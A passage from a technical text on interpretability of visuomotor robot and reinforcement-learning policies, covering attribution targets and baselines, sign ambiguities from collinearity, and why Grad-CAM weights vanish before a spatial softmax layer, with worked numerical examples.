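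With a spatial softmax, the sign of a cell's credit also depends on where the cell lies relative to the others. When the cup's handle extended into the middle cell, that cell correctly detected part of the cup but got a credit of −0.089, only because it lies to the left of the average position. If the main response were on the left instead, the same activation in that cell would get +0.089. A negative credit in a coordinate channel is therefore not evidence that the object is absent.

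The sign of the credit can be surprising even for a value estimate. In CoinRun, coins usually had positive credit and enemies negative credit, but in one frame the feature for buzzsaws, which kill the agent, had positive credit at one position and negative credit right next to it.

The researchers' best guess is collinearity, which means that two things always appear together, so training cannot determine how much each should count. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both versions make the same predictions on every level with the usual ending.

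In the second version, the wall's credit of −1% correctly describes the network, because the network's estimate would rise if the wall disappeared. This does not mean that walls are dangerous in the game or that the agent has learned to avoid them.

The researchers did not test this explanation for the buzzsaws. Mixed signs within one channel may also be normal at that depth. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that channels with large positive credits tended to have large negative ones too, and that this link weakened in later layers. They suggest that neighbouring parts of an image carry much the same information, and that early channels use opposite signs to cancel the overlap. Layer 2b of the CoinRun network is the third of five convolutional layers, so either explanation could apply. Neither fully explains the frames in which something unusual drives the network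 to extreme outputs. In those frames, most features had large credits of both signs, and part of the credit lay outside all the factored features. The researchers had no good explanation for this.

A robot that picks up cups faces the same ambiguity, because the gripper is beside the cup whenever the arm needs to slow down. If the arm should slow by 2 centimetres per second, the policy might subtract 1 for the cup and 1 for the gripper, or subtract 3 for the cup and add 1 for the gripper. The two policies behave identically until someone moves the cup away at the last moment. With only the gripper in view, the first policy still slows the arm by 1 centimetre per second, while the second speeds it up by 1.

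## Choosing the output to explain and the baseline

An image classifier gives each class a score, so we can explain why it answered "cup" by attributing the cup score. A robot policy has no such score. The PR2 policy of Levine and colleagues outputs seven torques, and the diffusion policy in *PointMapPolicy* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) outputs ten successive actions at once. Attribution methods can divide only a single number, the target, so the analyst must first reduce the action to one number. The choice of target affects what the attribution explains, as does the choice of baseline against which the credits are measured.

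### One movement, several scores

Suppose a gripper moves over the table at 3 centimetres per second to the right and 4 forward. Per unit of extra response, the cup channel changes these two speeds by 0.3 and 0.4, and an obstacle channel changes them by −0.4 and 0.3, which turns the gripper to the left. The table shows each channel's sensitivity for several targets:

| Target | Cup channel | Obstacle channel |
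|---|---|---|
| Speed to the right | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Speed forward | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Length of the action vector | 0.5 | 0 |
| Negative mean squared error, demonstrated action (3, 5) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The same, demonstrated action (3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| The same, demonstrated action (3, 3) | −0.4 | −0.3 |

A single component of the action is the easiest target to interpret because it has a unit and a direction. *Immersive Explainability* (De Heuvel, Müller et al., 2025) uses one for a mobile robot that outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. The robot takes 15 laser distance readings and the goal position as inputs instead of camera images, but the choice of target works the same way for vision models. The paper takes the gradient of the forward speed with respect to each distance reading. A high positive score means the robot would drive faster if there were more free space in that direction.

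Because this target leaves out steering, an obstacle that makes the robot swerve without slowing down scores zero. De Heuvel and colleagues left out the turning speed because they thought how the two speeds interact was too complex to explain to their users. They also dropped the signs and rescaled the scores in each frame to run from 0 to 1, so the top reading scores 1 even in a frame where no reading matters much. This is acceptable for ranking the objects in one scene, which was their purpose, but not for comparing scenes.

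An arm with many joints would need one set of scores per joint. Patil, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *AnyViewDex*, who control a seven-joint arm with a 16-joint hand, avoided this by using the length of the action vector (for a policy that outputs a distribution, the length of its mean):

‖u‖ = √(Σ u_k²)

∂‖u‖/∂a = Σ (u_k / ‖u‖) · ∂u_k/∂a

Here u_k is the k-th number in the action and a is an activation. The fractions weight each output by its part in the current movement, so a high score means the feature makes this movement larger. A feature that changes only the direction, like the obstacle channel in the table, scores zero, and moving left at full speed counts the same as moving right at full speed. The gradient does not exist when the length is exactly zero, so this target can't explain why an arm is standing still.

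The meaning of the length also depends on the kind of action. For velocities, it is an overall speed, but for target joint angles, it is the distance from the pose in which every angle is zero, a pose that usually has nothing to do with the task.

### Targets that need a recorded action

Some policies output a probability distribution over actions. Jian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Stitching*, studied one whose last layer describes a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves, over actions made up of eight numbers. They chose to explain the log-likelihood of the action in the training data, so a feature with a high score makes the demonstrated action more probable.

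Explaining the log-likelihood of a chosen action suits policies that have learned more than one way to do a task. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, the action distribution may have a peak for each side, and the average of the two would cause a collision. Attributing the log-likelihood of the leftward action gives credit to features that favour left over right, which attributing the action's length or the average action could easily miss.

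For a single bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the log-likelihood of a demonstrated action u* is

log π(u*) = −(u* − μ)² / (2σ²) − log σ + constant

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient of the log-likelihood of the demonstrated action u* with respect to the mean is (u* − μ)/σ², which is zero when the mean matches the demonstration. If the policy also outputs σ, the remaining credit goes to features that make the distribution narrower. In the frames the policy has learned best, explaining the log-likelihood may therefore show what makes the policy confident but almost nothing about what steers the arm.

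The negative squared error has the same weakness. *DynaFLIP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) used it for a policy that outputs a single action, and interpreted the resulting heat maps as showing the regions that most strongly support accurate predictions. That interpretation calls for caution, because in the last three rows of the table the cup channel has the same effect on the gripper but scores 0.4, 0 or −0.4 depending on whether the policy is slightly too slow, exactly right or slightly too fast. The gradient measures how much a stronger response from a feature would reduce the remaining error, so a feature scores zero when the action is already exactly right, even if it contributed to that action.

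Integrated gradients avoids most of this problem. If the baseline produces no movement and the demonstrated action is (3, 4), the negative error rises from −12.5 at the baseline to 0 at the actual activations. The features' attributions then sum to 12.5, even though the gradient at the end of the path is zero.

Targets based on a demonstration work only on frames for which somebody recorded the right action, and these usually do not include the policy's own failures. In a simulator, the missing actions can come from a teacher policy that can act from any state, like the one Patil and colleagues used to train their camera-based policy.

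For a diffusion policy, Jia and colleagues used the training loss as the target, since there is no class to score. In training, the program adds noise ε of strength σ to a recorded action sequence u*, and the network D has to recover the sequence from the noisy version and the observation s:

loss = w(σ) · ‖D(u* + ε, s, σ) − u*‖²

where w(σ) is a weight for each noise level. A feature that helps the network predict the sequence lowers the loss, so its gradient is negative, and anyone who wants helpful features to score positive should use the negative loss.

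The scores depend on the noise as well as on the image. Jia and colleagues use noise levels σ from 0.001 to 80. At the low end, the noisy sequence is nearly identical to the clean sequence, so the network can almost copy it without using the camera. At the high end, the noise hides the sequence, and the network has to rely almost entirely on the observation. Maps made at different noise levels may therefore look quite different. Averaging over many draws of the noise makes the result more stable, and it helps to report which levels the average includes.

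Another option needs no demonstration. The policy of Jia and colleagues turns random noise into actions in four deterministic steps, so fixing the initial noise fixes the actions for a given image. The sideways speed in the first action then depends only on the image, and can be attributed to it by backpropagating through all four steps. These attributions hold only for that initial noise, and different noise may send the arm round the other side of the obstacle.

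### From torques to the movement of the hand

The same torque moves the hand by different amounts at different joints, so simply adding up the credits for seven torques can give too much weight to joints that hardly move it. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, corrected for this in policies with the same general design as the PR2's. For each joint j, they used a model of the arm to calculate how far the hand would move, Δp_j, if only that joint's torque τ_j acted. The joint's weight is proportional to the movement per unit of torque:

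α_j ∝ Δp_j / τ_j

A feature's score is the sum of its credits for each joint's torque, weighted by α_j. A high score means the feature accounts for a lot of movement at the hand. Without a model of the arm, Kim and Choi set every α_j to 1, which treats all the joints alike.

They also replaced negative torques with their absolute values before dividing them up, because positive and negative credits would otherwise cancel and one of their attribution rules assumes positive outputs. This discards the torques' direction. Suppose the elbow's torque is 2 newton-metres and alone would move the hand 8 mm right, while the shoulder's is −3 newton-metres and alone would move it 6 mm left. The weighted absolute torques add up to 14 mm, but the hand moves only about 2 mm. A channel that drives both joints would look very important even if its effects nearly cancel.

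Signed weights would keep the direction. If w_j is the hand's movement to the right per newton-metre at joint j, the target is

rightward movement = Σ w_j · τ_j = 4 · 2 + 2 · (−3) = 2 mm

A positive credit then means "further right", as it does for a velocity. This version needs a separate sum for each direction, and the weights have to be recalculated as the arm changes pose.

### Value estimates do not choose the action

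Policies trained with reinforcement learning often also output a value estimate, which is an appealing target to explain because it is a single number with a clear meaning. The CoinRun study, *Understanding RL Vision*, mostly explained this output. The last layer of its network has one unit for the value and nine for the scores of the possible actions. During play, the program picks an action using only the nine scores, so deleting the value unit after training would not change how the agent plays.

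The researchers found frames in which the value estimate changed but the agent's behaviour did not. In one, a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall triggered the coin feature, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In another, the crouching agent itself triggered the buzzsaw feature, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. Attribution to the value explained these changes in the estimate well, but it would have explained the agent's movements in those frames poorly.

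Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things to explain: an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and predictions of the outcome. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign gives the direction and distance to the destination, but the car uses only the direction, so the direction gets the credit for a right turn. The distance doesn't affect how the car drives, but it helps predict how long the trip will take, so it can get credit for a value estimate.

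*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concludes that Shapley explanations of a value function have no relation to the agent's performance or behaviour. (Shapley values are credits from game theory that average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known.) The paper is right that the calculation alone can't establish such a relation. But when the value and action outputs share a backbone, training often makes them rely on the same features, so credit for the value may still help in choosing which features to examine next, provided their effect is then confirmed on the action output.

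Attributing an action to its inputs doesn't show whether the action affected the outcome. In the road-sign example, the sign determined the turn at the first junction, but turning left would have led to the destination by an equally long route. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar objection to explanations that only try to reproduce the agent's actions, arguing that they explain the neural network more than the agent and can assign credit wrongly. Explaining the network is the aim when someone wants to know what moves a robot's arm, so the objection matters mainly when they want to know why the robot succeeds.

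When a policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the usual target is an action's probability. *ReShap* (2026) uses this target except for deterministic policies, where it uses the action itself. An action's raw score is riskier because it can include effects common to all actions. In CoinRun, a feature that adds 2 to all nine scores gets a credit of 2 for "jump" but changes no probability. The difference between two scores, such as "jump" minus "run right", removes these common effects and shows why the agent favoured one action over the other. Differences are also the better target for agents that have no separate policy and take the action with the highest estimated return, because only the differences between their value estimates affect the choice.

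### A cup at the centre of the image

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of target. Take a policy that moves the gripper sideways towards a cup:

speed = 0.8 · (cup − gripper)

where both inputs are coordinates from a spatial softmax, from −1 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right. The cup is at the centre, at 0, and the gripper is at −0.5, so the speed is 0.4 to the right.

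With zero as the baseline for both coordinates, the cup gets a credit of 0.8 · (0 − 0) = 0, and the gripper gets all the credit, −0.8 · (−0.5 − 0) = 0.4. Yet the arm is heading straight for the cup, and its sensitivity to the cup's coordinate is 0.8 wherever the cup is in the image.

Zero is a reasonable baseline for a channel's average response after a ReLU, because it means that the channel detected nothing. It is a problem for a coordinate, where it means the middle of the image, and only by convention. If the program measured coordinates from the left edge instead, the cup would be at 1 and the gripper at 0.5. The speed would still be 0.4, but the credits relative to a zero baseline would be 0.8 for the cup and −0.4 for the gripper.

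Attributing to the activation maps instead of the coordinates doesn't help. As in the earlier three-cell example, a response in the middle cell can't move a coordinate that is already 0. If the cup channel is active only in that cell, integrated gradients from an all-zero map gives every cell zero credit, even though the channel is responding strongly to the cup the arm is reaching for.

Other baselines give other answers for the same frame:

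| Baseline | Cup | Gripper | Baseline speed | Cup's credit | Gripper's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average over the training frames | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
| Same scene, cup moved to the gripper | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The zero baseline represents a scene in which the gripper has already reached a cup at the centre. Compared with that scene, the arm moves because the gripper is too far left. The first row is therefore sensible, but few people would think to make that comparison.

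### Averages and counterfactual frames

The average baseline shows how the present frame differs from a typical one. For example, if a cup is further left than usual and this slows the arm, the cup gets negative credit. This baseline is helpful for studying an odd frame or a failure. It is less helpful for explaining routine behaviour, because a feature that always has the same value gets no credit, however much the policy depends on it.

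Averaging the coordinates and averaging the maps also give different baselines. Suppose the cup channel's map is (0, 0, 4) in two frames and (4, 0, 0) in a third. The average of the three coordinates is 0.32, but the average of the three maps is (1.33, 0, 2.67), which gives a coordinate of 0.55. The averaged map shows two faint cups, a scene that the policy never received as input. Using real frames as baselines one at a time and averaging the resulting credits avoids such blends at the baseline, but takes more computation.

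Beechey and colleagues likewise prefer averages over states that the agent actually visits to a fixed placeholder. Ordinary training doesn't teach a policy that a zero means "unknown". They compare two cars that behave identically when both parts of the road sign, the direction and the distance, are visible. The first car would choose at random without the direction, while the second could recognise the right turn from either part. For the probability of turning right, the direction gets a credit of 0.5 and the distance 0 in the first car, while each gets 0.25 in the second. The credits thus depend on what the car would do with part of the sign missing, which can't be determined from its behaviour at the junction.

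To fill in a missing feature, Beechey and colleagues mainly average over visited states that match the features still known. This keeps the combinations realistic, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. If the gripper is always beside the cup, the position of one carries information about the other, so both get credit even if the head uses only one. Drawing the missing feature independently of the rest gives an ignored feature exactly zero credit, but also produces scenes that could never occur. Independent sampling is better for finding out what the head uses.

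A counterfactual frame is a second picture of the same scene with one thing changed. On a real robot, someone can hold the arm still, move the cup and take another picture, while a simulator can render the second frame. In the last row of the table, the cup gets all the credit, which matches the ordinary answer to "why is the arm moving right?" The credit still depends on where the cup is in the counterfactual frame. If it were at the right edge, the baseline speed would be 1.2 and the cup's credit would be −0.8, because moving the cup from there to the centre makes the arm slower. Shadows and reflections that move with the cup will also get some of the credit.

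A practical rule is to phrase the question as "why this rather than that?", where "this" determines the target and "that" determines the baseline. For "why is the arm moving right rather than staying still?", the target is the signed sideways speed and the baseline is a frame in which the arm would stay still, such as one with the cup at the gripper. As a target, error against a demonstration suits questions about accuracy, and the value estimate suits questions about what the agent predicts. Zero is a suitable baseline only where it means that something is absent. Running the policy on both the actual input and the baseline before computing credits is useful because, if the two outputs are nearly equal, the credits must be small or cancel out.

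## Drawing heat maps, and why Grad-CAM can fail on spatial softmax

A heat map is a grid of numbers, one per pixel or cell, drawn in colour over the camera image. The numbers can be attributions, activations, gradients or products of these. The resulting maps tend to look alike, with a warm-coloured patch over some part of the table, but the meaning of the patch depends on how the numbers were calculated. Grad-CAM, a very popular method, comes from image classification. When applied just before a spatial softmax, it can return all zeros, which the display software may then turn into a convincing picture.

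### Input gradients and blurred patches

The cheapest heat map takes one backward pass from the target G to the pixels. At position (i, j) it shows

S(i, j) = the largest |∂G/∂x_k(i, j)| over the three colours k

In a gradient map, a pixel is bright if a slight change in its colour would change the action. The map measures only sensitivity, and on deep networks it usually looks like speckle. Multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value gives a rough attribution with a black image as the baseline. A black cup then gets zero attribution, because its pixels are already at the baseline.

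Perturbation maps replace the gradient with an experiment. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the frame, run the agent on the altered frame and record how far its action scores move:

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · blur(I)

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

M is a soft round mask, equal to 1 at position (i, j) and fading to 0 around it. π(I) is the list of action scores. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction of an 84×84-pixel image takes 289 forward passes. For a robot, the action vector can replace the scores, once its components are scaled so that metres and radians are comparable.

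A perturbation map shows the measured effect of a real change to the input, and it works with any head. However, squaring removes the direction of the effect, and a blur changes little where the image is already smooth. With spatial softmax, the map can also be dark where the arm is heading. If the cup is in the middle of the image, its coordinate is 0, and it stays 0 even if the blur removes all activation from the cup channel.

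### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the activation maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last. It first averages the gradient of the target over all positions of each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

α_c = (1 / HW) · Σ ∂G/∂F_c(i, j)

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

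L(i, j) = max(0, Σ α_c · F_c(i, j))

Finally, the program enlarges this small grid to the size of the image and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. In a classifier, G is the score of a class. *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) used the probability of an action for a simulated drone that could go left, forward or right. Jian and colleagues used the log-likelihood of a demonstrated action.

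For example, a head might average each channel over a row of three cells and compute speed = 2 · cup − 3 · hand from the averages. If the cup channel's activations are 0, 0 and 3, and the hand channel's are 3, 0 and 0, both averages are 1, so the speed is −1 and the arm backs away. The gradient is 2/3 in every cell of the cup channel and −1 in every cell of the hand channel, so Grad-CAM uses these values as the channel weights. The weighted sum of the activations is −3, 0 and 2 across the three cells, which adds up to the speed. Grad-CAM then sets the negative value to zero, so the map highlights only the cup on the right, although the arm is backing away because of the hand on the left.

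The rectification makes sense for a classifier, where the aim is to find what supports a class. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, leaving out the rectification raised the error in locating objects from about 60% to 75%. For a speed or a torque, the sign gives the direction, so keeping both signs in the map and drawing them in two colours is better.

FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret introduced in 2019, draws on every layer instead of one. If ReLUs are a network's only nonlinearities, its output can be written as

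G = Σ x · ∂G/∂x + Σ b · ∂G/∂b

The first sum runs over the pixels, and the second over the constants b that the layers add, counted separately at each position. FullGrad makes a map from each group of products, takes absolute values, rescales and enlarges the maps, and adds them up. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows such maps for robot policies built on a ResNet-18 with spatial softmax. The equation isn't exact for those policies, because the softmax and the group normalisation in their backbones are nonlinear in other ways, so the brightness of a region doesn't measure how much that region contributes to the action.

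| Heat map | Number at each position | What it displays |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | Response of one channel | Activation |
| Input gradient | Size of the gradient at the pixel | Sensitivity |
| Grad-CAM | Activation times the channel's average gradient, summed over channels | A mixture, in which activations alone determine the places |
| Gradient times activation | Activation times the gradient in the same cell, summed over channels | Approximate attribution, with zero as the baseline |
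| FullGrad | Absolute products from all layers | A mixture without signs |
| Perturbation map | Change in the action after a local blur | Measured effect of the blur |

### Averaging suits a head that averages

If the head takes the mean of each map, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel. Averaging the gradient over the cells therefore loses no information, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as multiplying gradient and activation cell by cell. The two methods no longer agree if the head treats positions differently.

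Suppose the head flattens the maps, and its weights for the cup channel are 0 on the left, 0 in the middle and 3 on the right. The activations are 4, 0 and 1, so the output is 3, all from the right cell. Grad-CAM averages the three weights to 1 and multiplies each activation by that average, which gives a heat map of 4, 0 and 1. The brightest spot is on the left, where the channel has no effect on the output.

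Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem. With one weight per channel, Grad-CAM can only scale a whole activation map or flip its sign, while the gradient may call for raising one cell and reversing another. Their alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging:

L(i, j) = Σ ∂G/∂F_c(i, j) · F_c(i, j)

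The map is the gradient times the activation, summed over channels at each position. If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the products are the terms it adds up to get the output. The map is then exact, apart from the layer's bias. Draelos and Carin state that this guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers. Most robot policies have several. The PR2 policy of Levine and colleagues, for instance, has three after its spatial softmax.

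Grad-CAM maps often look better than HiResCAM maps, though they are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and better focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. A neat fit to the object is therefore weak evidence that a map is right. Draelos and Carin also argue against scoring explanations by their overlap with the object, since a network may be using the background.

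*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (Yamauchi, 2024) reports that maps based on averaged gradients may also highlight only part of the regions that matter to an object detector. Like a robot policy, a detector has to output where something is, so its gradients are likely to vary from place to place.

### Before a spatial softmax, the weights are zero

A spatial softmax ignores any constant added to a whole activation map. Let G be an output that depends on a channel's map F only through this layer, and let F + d be the same map with d added to every cell. Then, for any number d,

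G(F + d) = G(F)

The right side does not change with d, so the left side can't either. But if d rises slightly, the left side changes at a rate equal to the sum of the gradients over all cells. That sum must therefore be zero:

Σ ∂G/∂F(i, j) = 0

Grad-CAM's weight is this sum divided by the number of cells, so it is also zero. In the earlier three-cell attribution example, the activations were 0, 0 and 2, and the gradients of the coordinate were −0.179, −0.072 and 0.251. These gradients sum to zero, so Grad-CAM returns 0 for all three cells, even though the cup fully determines the arm's speed.

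The argument holds for any frame, temperature, number of layers after the softmax and target, whether the target is a torque, a log-likelihood, a value estimate or a diffusion loss. The gradient formula given earlier, which *Dive Deeper into Integral Pose Regression* (Gu, Yang and Yao, 2022) also derives, leads to the same result. The formula multiplies each cell's weight by its signed distance from the coordinate, and these products always sum to zero.

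The 1 by 1 convolution that usually precedes the softmax doesn't help. Each mixed map is

M_k(i, j) = b_k + Σ w_kc · F_c(i, j)

Adding d to every cell of channel c adds w_kc · d to every cell of mixed map k. This uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output, so the Grad-CAM weights are zero for both the mixed maps and the backbone channels that feed them.

*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging loses in general. Averaging keeps only the part of a channel's gradient that is the same in every cell. The two extremes are average pooling, where that part is the whole gradient, and a spatial softmax, where it is zero by the result above. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes a related problem in image classifiers, whose final softmax ignores a constant added to all class scores. Changes that leave the class probabilities untouched can still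 distort the classifier's heat map.

### When the cancellation is incomplete

The result requires the softmax to be the only path from the layer to the output. If the head also receives each feature map's average, the gradients over that map sum to the average's effect on the output. Grad-CAM then produces a heat map that looks normal but shows only the effect of the averages and omits the coordinates.

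The Grad-CAM weight also depends on whether the program reads the layer before or after its ReLU. Suppose the three values before the ReLU are −1, −1 and 2. Adding a small constant to all three raises only the right cell's output, because the other two stay at zero, so the softmax no longer receives a uniform shift. The gradients are 0, 0 and 0.251, and the weight is 0.084. If the values are 1, 1 and 3 instead, the ReLU passes all of them, the coordinate is the same 0.68 and the weight is zero again. The weight changes with whether the background is just above or just below zero, which makes no difference to the arm here. Group normalisation or a zero-padded 3 by 3 convolution between the chosen layer and the softmax also generally prevents the gradients from cancelling exactly.

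Whether the result applies to a published heat map therefore depends on exactly which layer the map uses. Jian and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for policies with a ResNet-18 and a spatial softmax, using activations from the "last convolutional layer". In a standard ResNet-18, the output of that convolution still passes through a normalisation, an addition and a ReLU, so its Grad-CAM weights need not be zero, and the algebra alone does not justify rejecting the maps.

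### A picture made of rounding error

Gradients that should cancel rarely sum to exactly zero on a computer. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, the sum may be a few times 10⁻⁸.

Suppose the cup channel, with activations of 0, 0 and 2, gets a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁸, and a table channel, with activations of 6, 5 and 4, gets −1 × 10⁻⁸. The weighted sum is −6, −5 and 2, all times 10⁻⁸. Rectifying leaves only the right cell, and dividing by the largest value turns it into 1, so the heat map highlights only the cup. If the rounding errors had the opposite signs, the same steps would give 1, 0.83 and 0, and the heat map would highlight the table instead. Both maps look plausible because their shapes come from real activation maps.

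The check is to look at the weights before any rescaling. For each channel, compare the sum of the gradients with the sum of their sizes:

ratio = |Σ ∂G/∂F(i, j)| / Σ |∂G/∂F(i, j)|

Average pooling gives a ratio of 1. A ratio around one ten-millionth means the gradients have cancelled and the map shows rounding error. If every gradient is zero, the ratio is undefined and the channel has no local effect. Some display code adds a small constant to the divisor, which may leave the map dark instead, so a dark map from such code is not evidence that the policy ignores the camera.

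### Maps that work with a spatial softmax

The easiest fix is to multiply the gradients by the activations before summing, as HiResCAM does. In the three-cell example, this correctly marks only the right cell. Integrated gradients at the same layer marks the same cell and also avoids the saturation problem described earlier, which can make a channel with a sharply peaked softmax nearly vanish from the map beside one with a diffuse softmax.

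In both maps, a uniform rise in a channel's values distorts the credits of its cells, as shown earlier. Subtracting the channel's smallest value from all its cells before the calculation removes the distortion without changing the policy's output. FullGrad has a similar flaw because it takes absolute values cell by cell. A constant that a layer adds just before the softmax cannot affect the action, but the products for that constant don't cancel and can still brighten the map.

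Integrated gradients can also go all the way to the pixels. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Diagnosing Pose Estimation with Attributions*, did this for pose-estimation networks, including one that computes coordinates with the same kind of softmax. Their target rises towards 1 as the predicted joint approaches its true position J*:

G = exp(−0.3 · ‖J − J*‖²)

One study of joint localization found that a black baseline gave dark pixels too little attribution, so it started from a heavily blurred image and sharpened it step by step. As the image sharpens, the outlines of the body and hand appear, which are important for locating joints. The attributions were concentrated around ankles and wrists but more spread out for hips and shoulders. A heat map for a cup's coordinate may likewise extend beyond the cup without being wrong, if the network uses the surroundings to locate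 the cup.

Moving Grad-CAM to an earlier layer usually avoids weights of exactly zero, because the ReLUs and image borders between that layer and the spatial softmax keep the gradients from cancelling completely. But the weights then partly measure how much the ReLUs and borders disrupt the cancellation, which makes them hard to interpret. *Grad-CAM* also reports that its maps locate objects progressively worse in shallower layers of classifiers. An earlier layer is more useful with the cell-by-cell product, which benefits from the layer's finer grid.

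The most direct way to visualize such a policy is to plot the coordinates themselves. LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, describes the output of its spatial softmax as the "center of mass" of each channel's activations. Drawing these 32 or 64 points over the frame shows everything the head receives from that camera, including a cup in the middle of the image, to which the cell-by-cell methods assign zero credit. The points show position but not importance. Making each point's size proportional to the gradient of the action with respect to its coordinate also shows how sensitive the action is to that point.

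The pull towards the centre described earlier can put a dot where there is no object. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* shows that this error grows with distance from the centre. Drawing the softmax weights p(i, j) behind the dot shows whether it marks one sharp response, two separate ones or none.

### Nine cells for an 84-pixel image

A heat map from a convolutional layer has the same resolution as the layer. For an 84 by 84 pixel image, the last stage of the ResNet-18 that Chen and colleagues studied has 3 by 3 cells, so a heat map from it contains nine numbers. The program then enlarges the map to the image's 7,056 pixels.

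Heat maps are usually enlarged with bilinear interpolation, which turns a single active cell in the middle into a glow that fades out over 28 pixels in each direction. The glow has the same smooth outline whether the object is a cup, a screw or a hand, even though it may seem to follow the object's shape. Drawing the nine cells as plain blocks is uglier but shows the map's actual resolution.

The glow may also be in the wrong place. With the standard padding of a ResNet-18, the receptive fields of the three columns are centred on pixels 0, 32 and 64, counting from the left edge. Ordinary enlargement treats the columns as equal tiles with centres near pixels 14, 42 and 70. It therefore shifts the map to the right by about 14 pixels in the first column and 6 in the last, and downwards by the same amounts. The same correction applies to plotted coordinates. In LeRobot's convention, −1 and 1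 stand for the first and last cells and not the edges of the image, so for this backbone the position in pixels is

pixel = 32 · (x + 1)

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues give a rule for choosing a finer layer. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image occupies about ρ · H · W cells, and they argue that it should occupy at least four, two in each direction, for the peak of the map to land on it reliably. For a cup of 20 by 20 pixels in an 84-pixel image, ρ is 5.7%:

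| ResNet-18 stage | Activation map | Cells covered by the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 × 21 | 25 |
| 2 | 11 × 11 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 6 × 6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 | 0.5 |

By this rule, the second stage is the deepest one that can locate the cup. In tests on brain scans and photographs, combining a finer layer with the last one put the heat map's peak on the target 21 percentage points more often for the smallest targets, but only 1 point more often for the largest. The tests used classifiers, and the score measures location rather than faithfulness to the network. Receptive fields also remain wide on a finer grid, so a cell in the second stage may still be bright because of something outside it.

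The coarse grid may limit the robot's performance as well as the heat map's detail. Chen and colleagues removed the last ResNet stage, which gave spatial softmax a finer feature map. The success rate on a delicate tool-hanging task rose slightly, from 4.7% to 7.3%, but the policy still failed nearly every time.

A policy can locate objects more precisely than its heat map shows. If a cup moves gradually from the middle cell of a row to the right one, the activations might go from 0, 2, 0 through 0, 2, 2 to 0, 0, 2. The spatial softmax coordinate then goes from 0 through 0.40 to 0.68, and intermediate activations give intermediate values. The head can use these differences to steer, but on a nine-cell heat map they appear only as slight changes in brightness between neighbouring blocks.

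## Comparing what a feature detects with what it does

Example frames show what a channel responds to, and attributions show how much the response adds to an action. In any one frame the two can combine in four ways. The table uses an arm that reaches for a cup, with its sideways speed as the target:

| Response | Credit | Example on the robot | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | The cup channel responds and the arm moves towards the cup | Whether the credit persists when the cup is somewhere new |
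| Strong | Near zero | The wood-grain channel responds to the table, but the head ignores it | Whether credits cancel, and whether the method saturates |
| None | Large | No hand is in view, and the arm moves faster than it does on average | Which baseline produced the credit |
| None | Near zero | The hand channel is inactive because no hand is in view | The gradient, and frames that do contain a hand |

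An inactive channel can get credit only if the baseline is not zero. In the one-line policy near the start, for example, the inactive hand channel got most of the credit when the baseline was its training average.

A channel can respond strongly but get no credit for several reasons, and only one of them, the head giving the channel no weight, means that the policy doesn't use it. The cause may also be one of the cases described earlier: two cups that pull the arm in opposite directions, a cup at the centre of the image, or a saturated softmax. Or the channel may control the gripper's fingers, an effect that credit computed for sideways speed doesn't include. Plotting response against credit over a few hundred frames, once for each output, usually identifies the cause. If the head gives the channel no weight, its credit is zero in every plot, while two cups or a centred cup affect only some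 of the frames.

An inactive channel with zero attribution may be useless, or it may detect something rare, as the hand channel does. Ranking channels by their average attribution over ordinary frames would put a channel that detects something rare last, even if it can reverse the arm's motion.

### Credits throughout a ResNet-50

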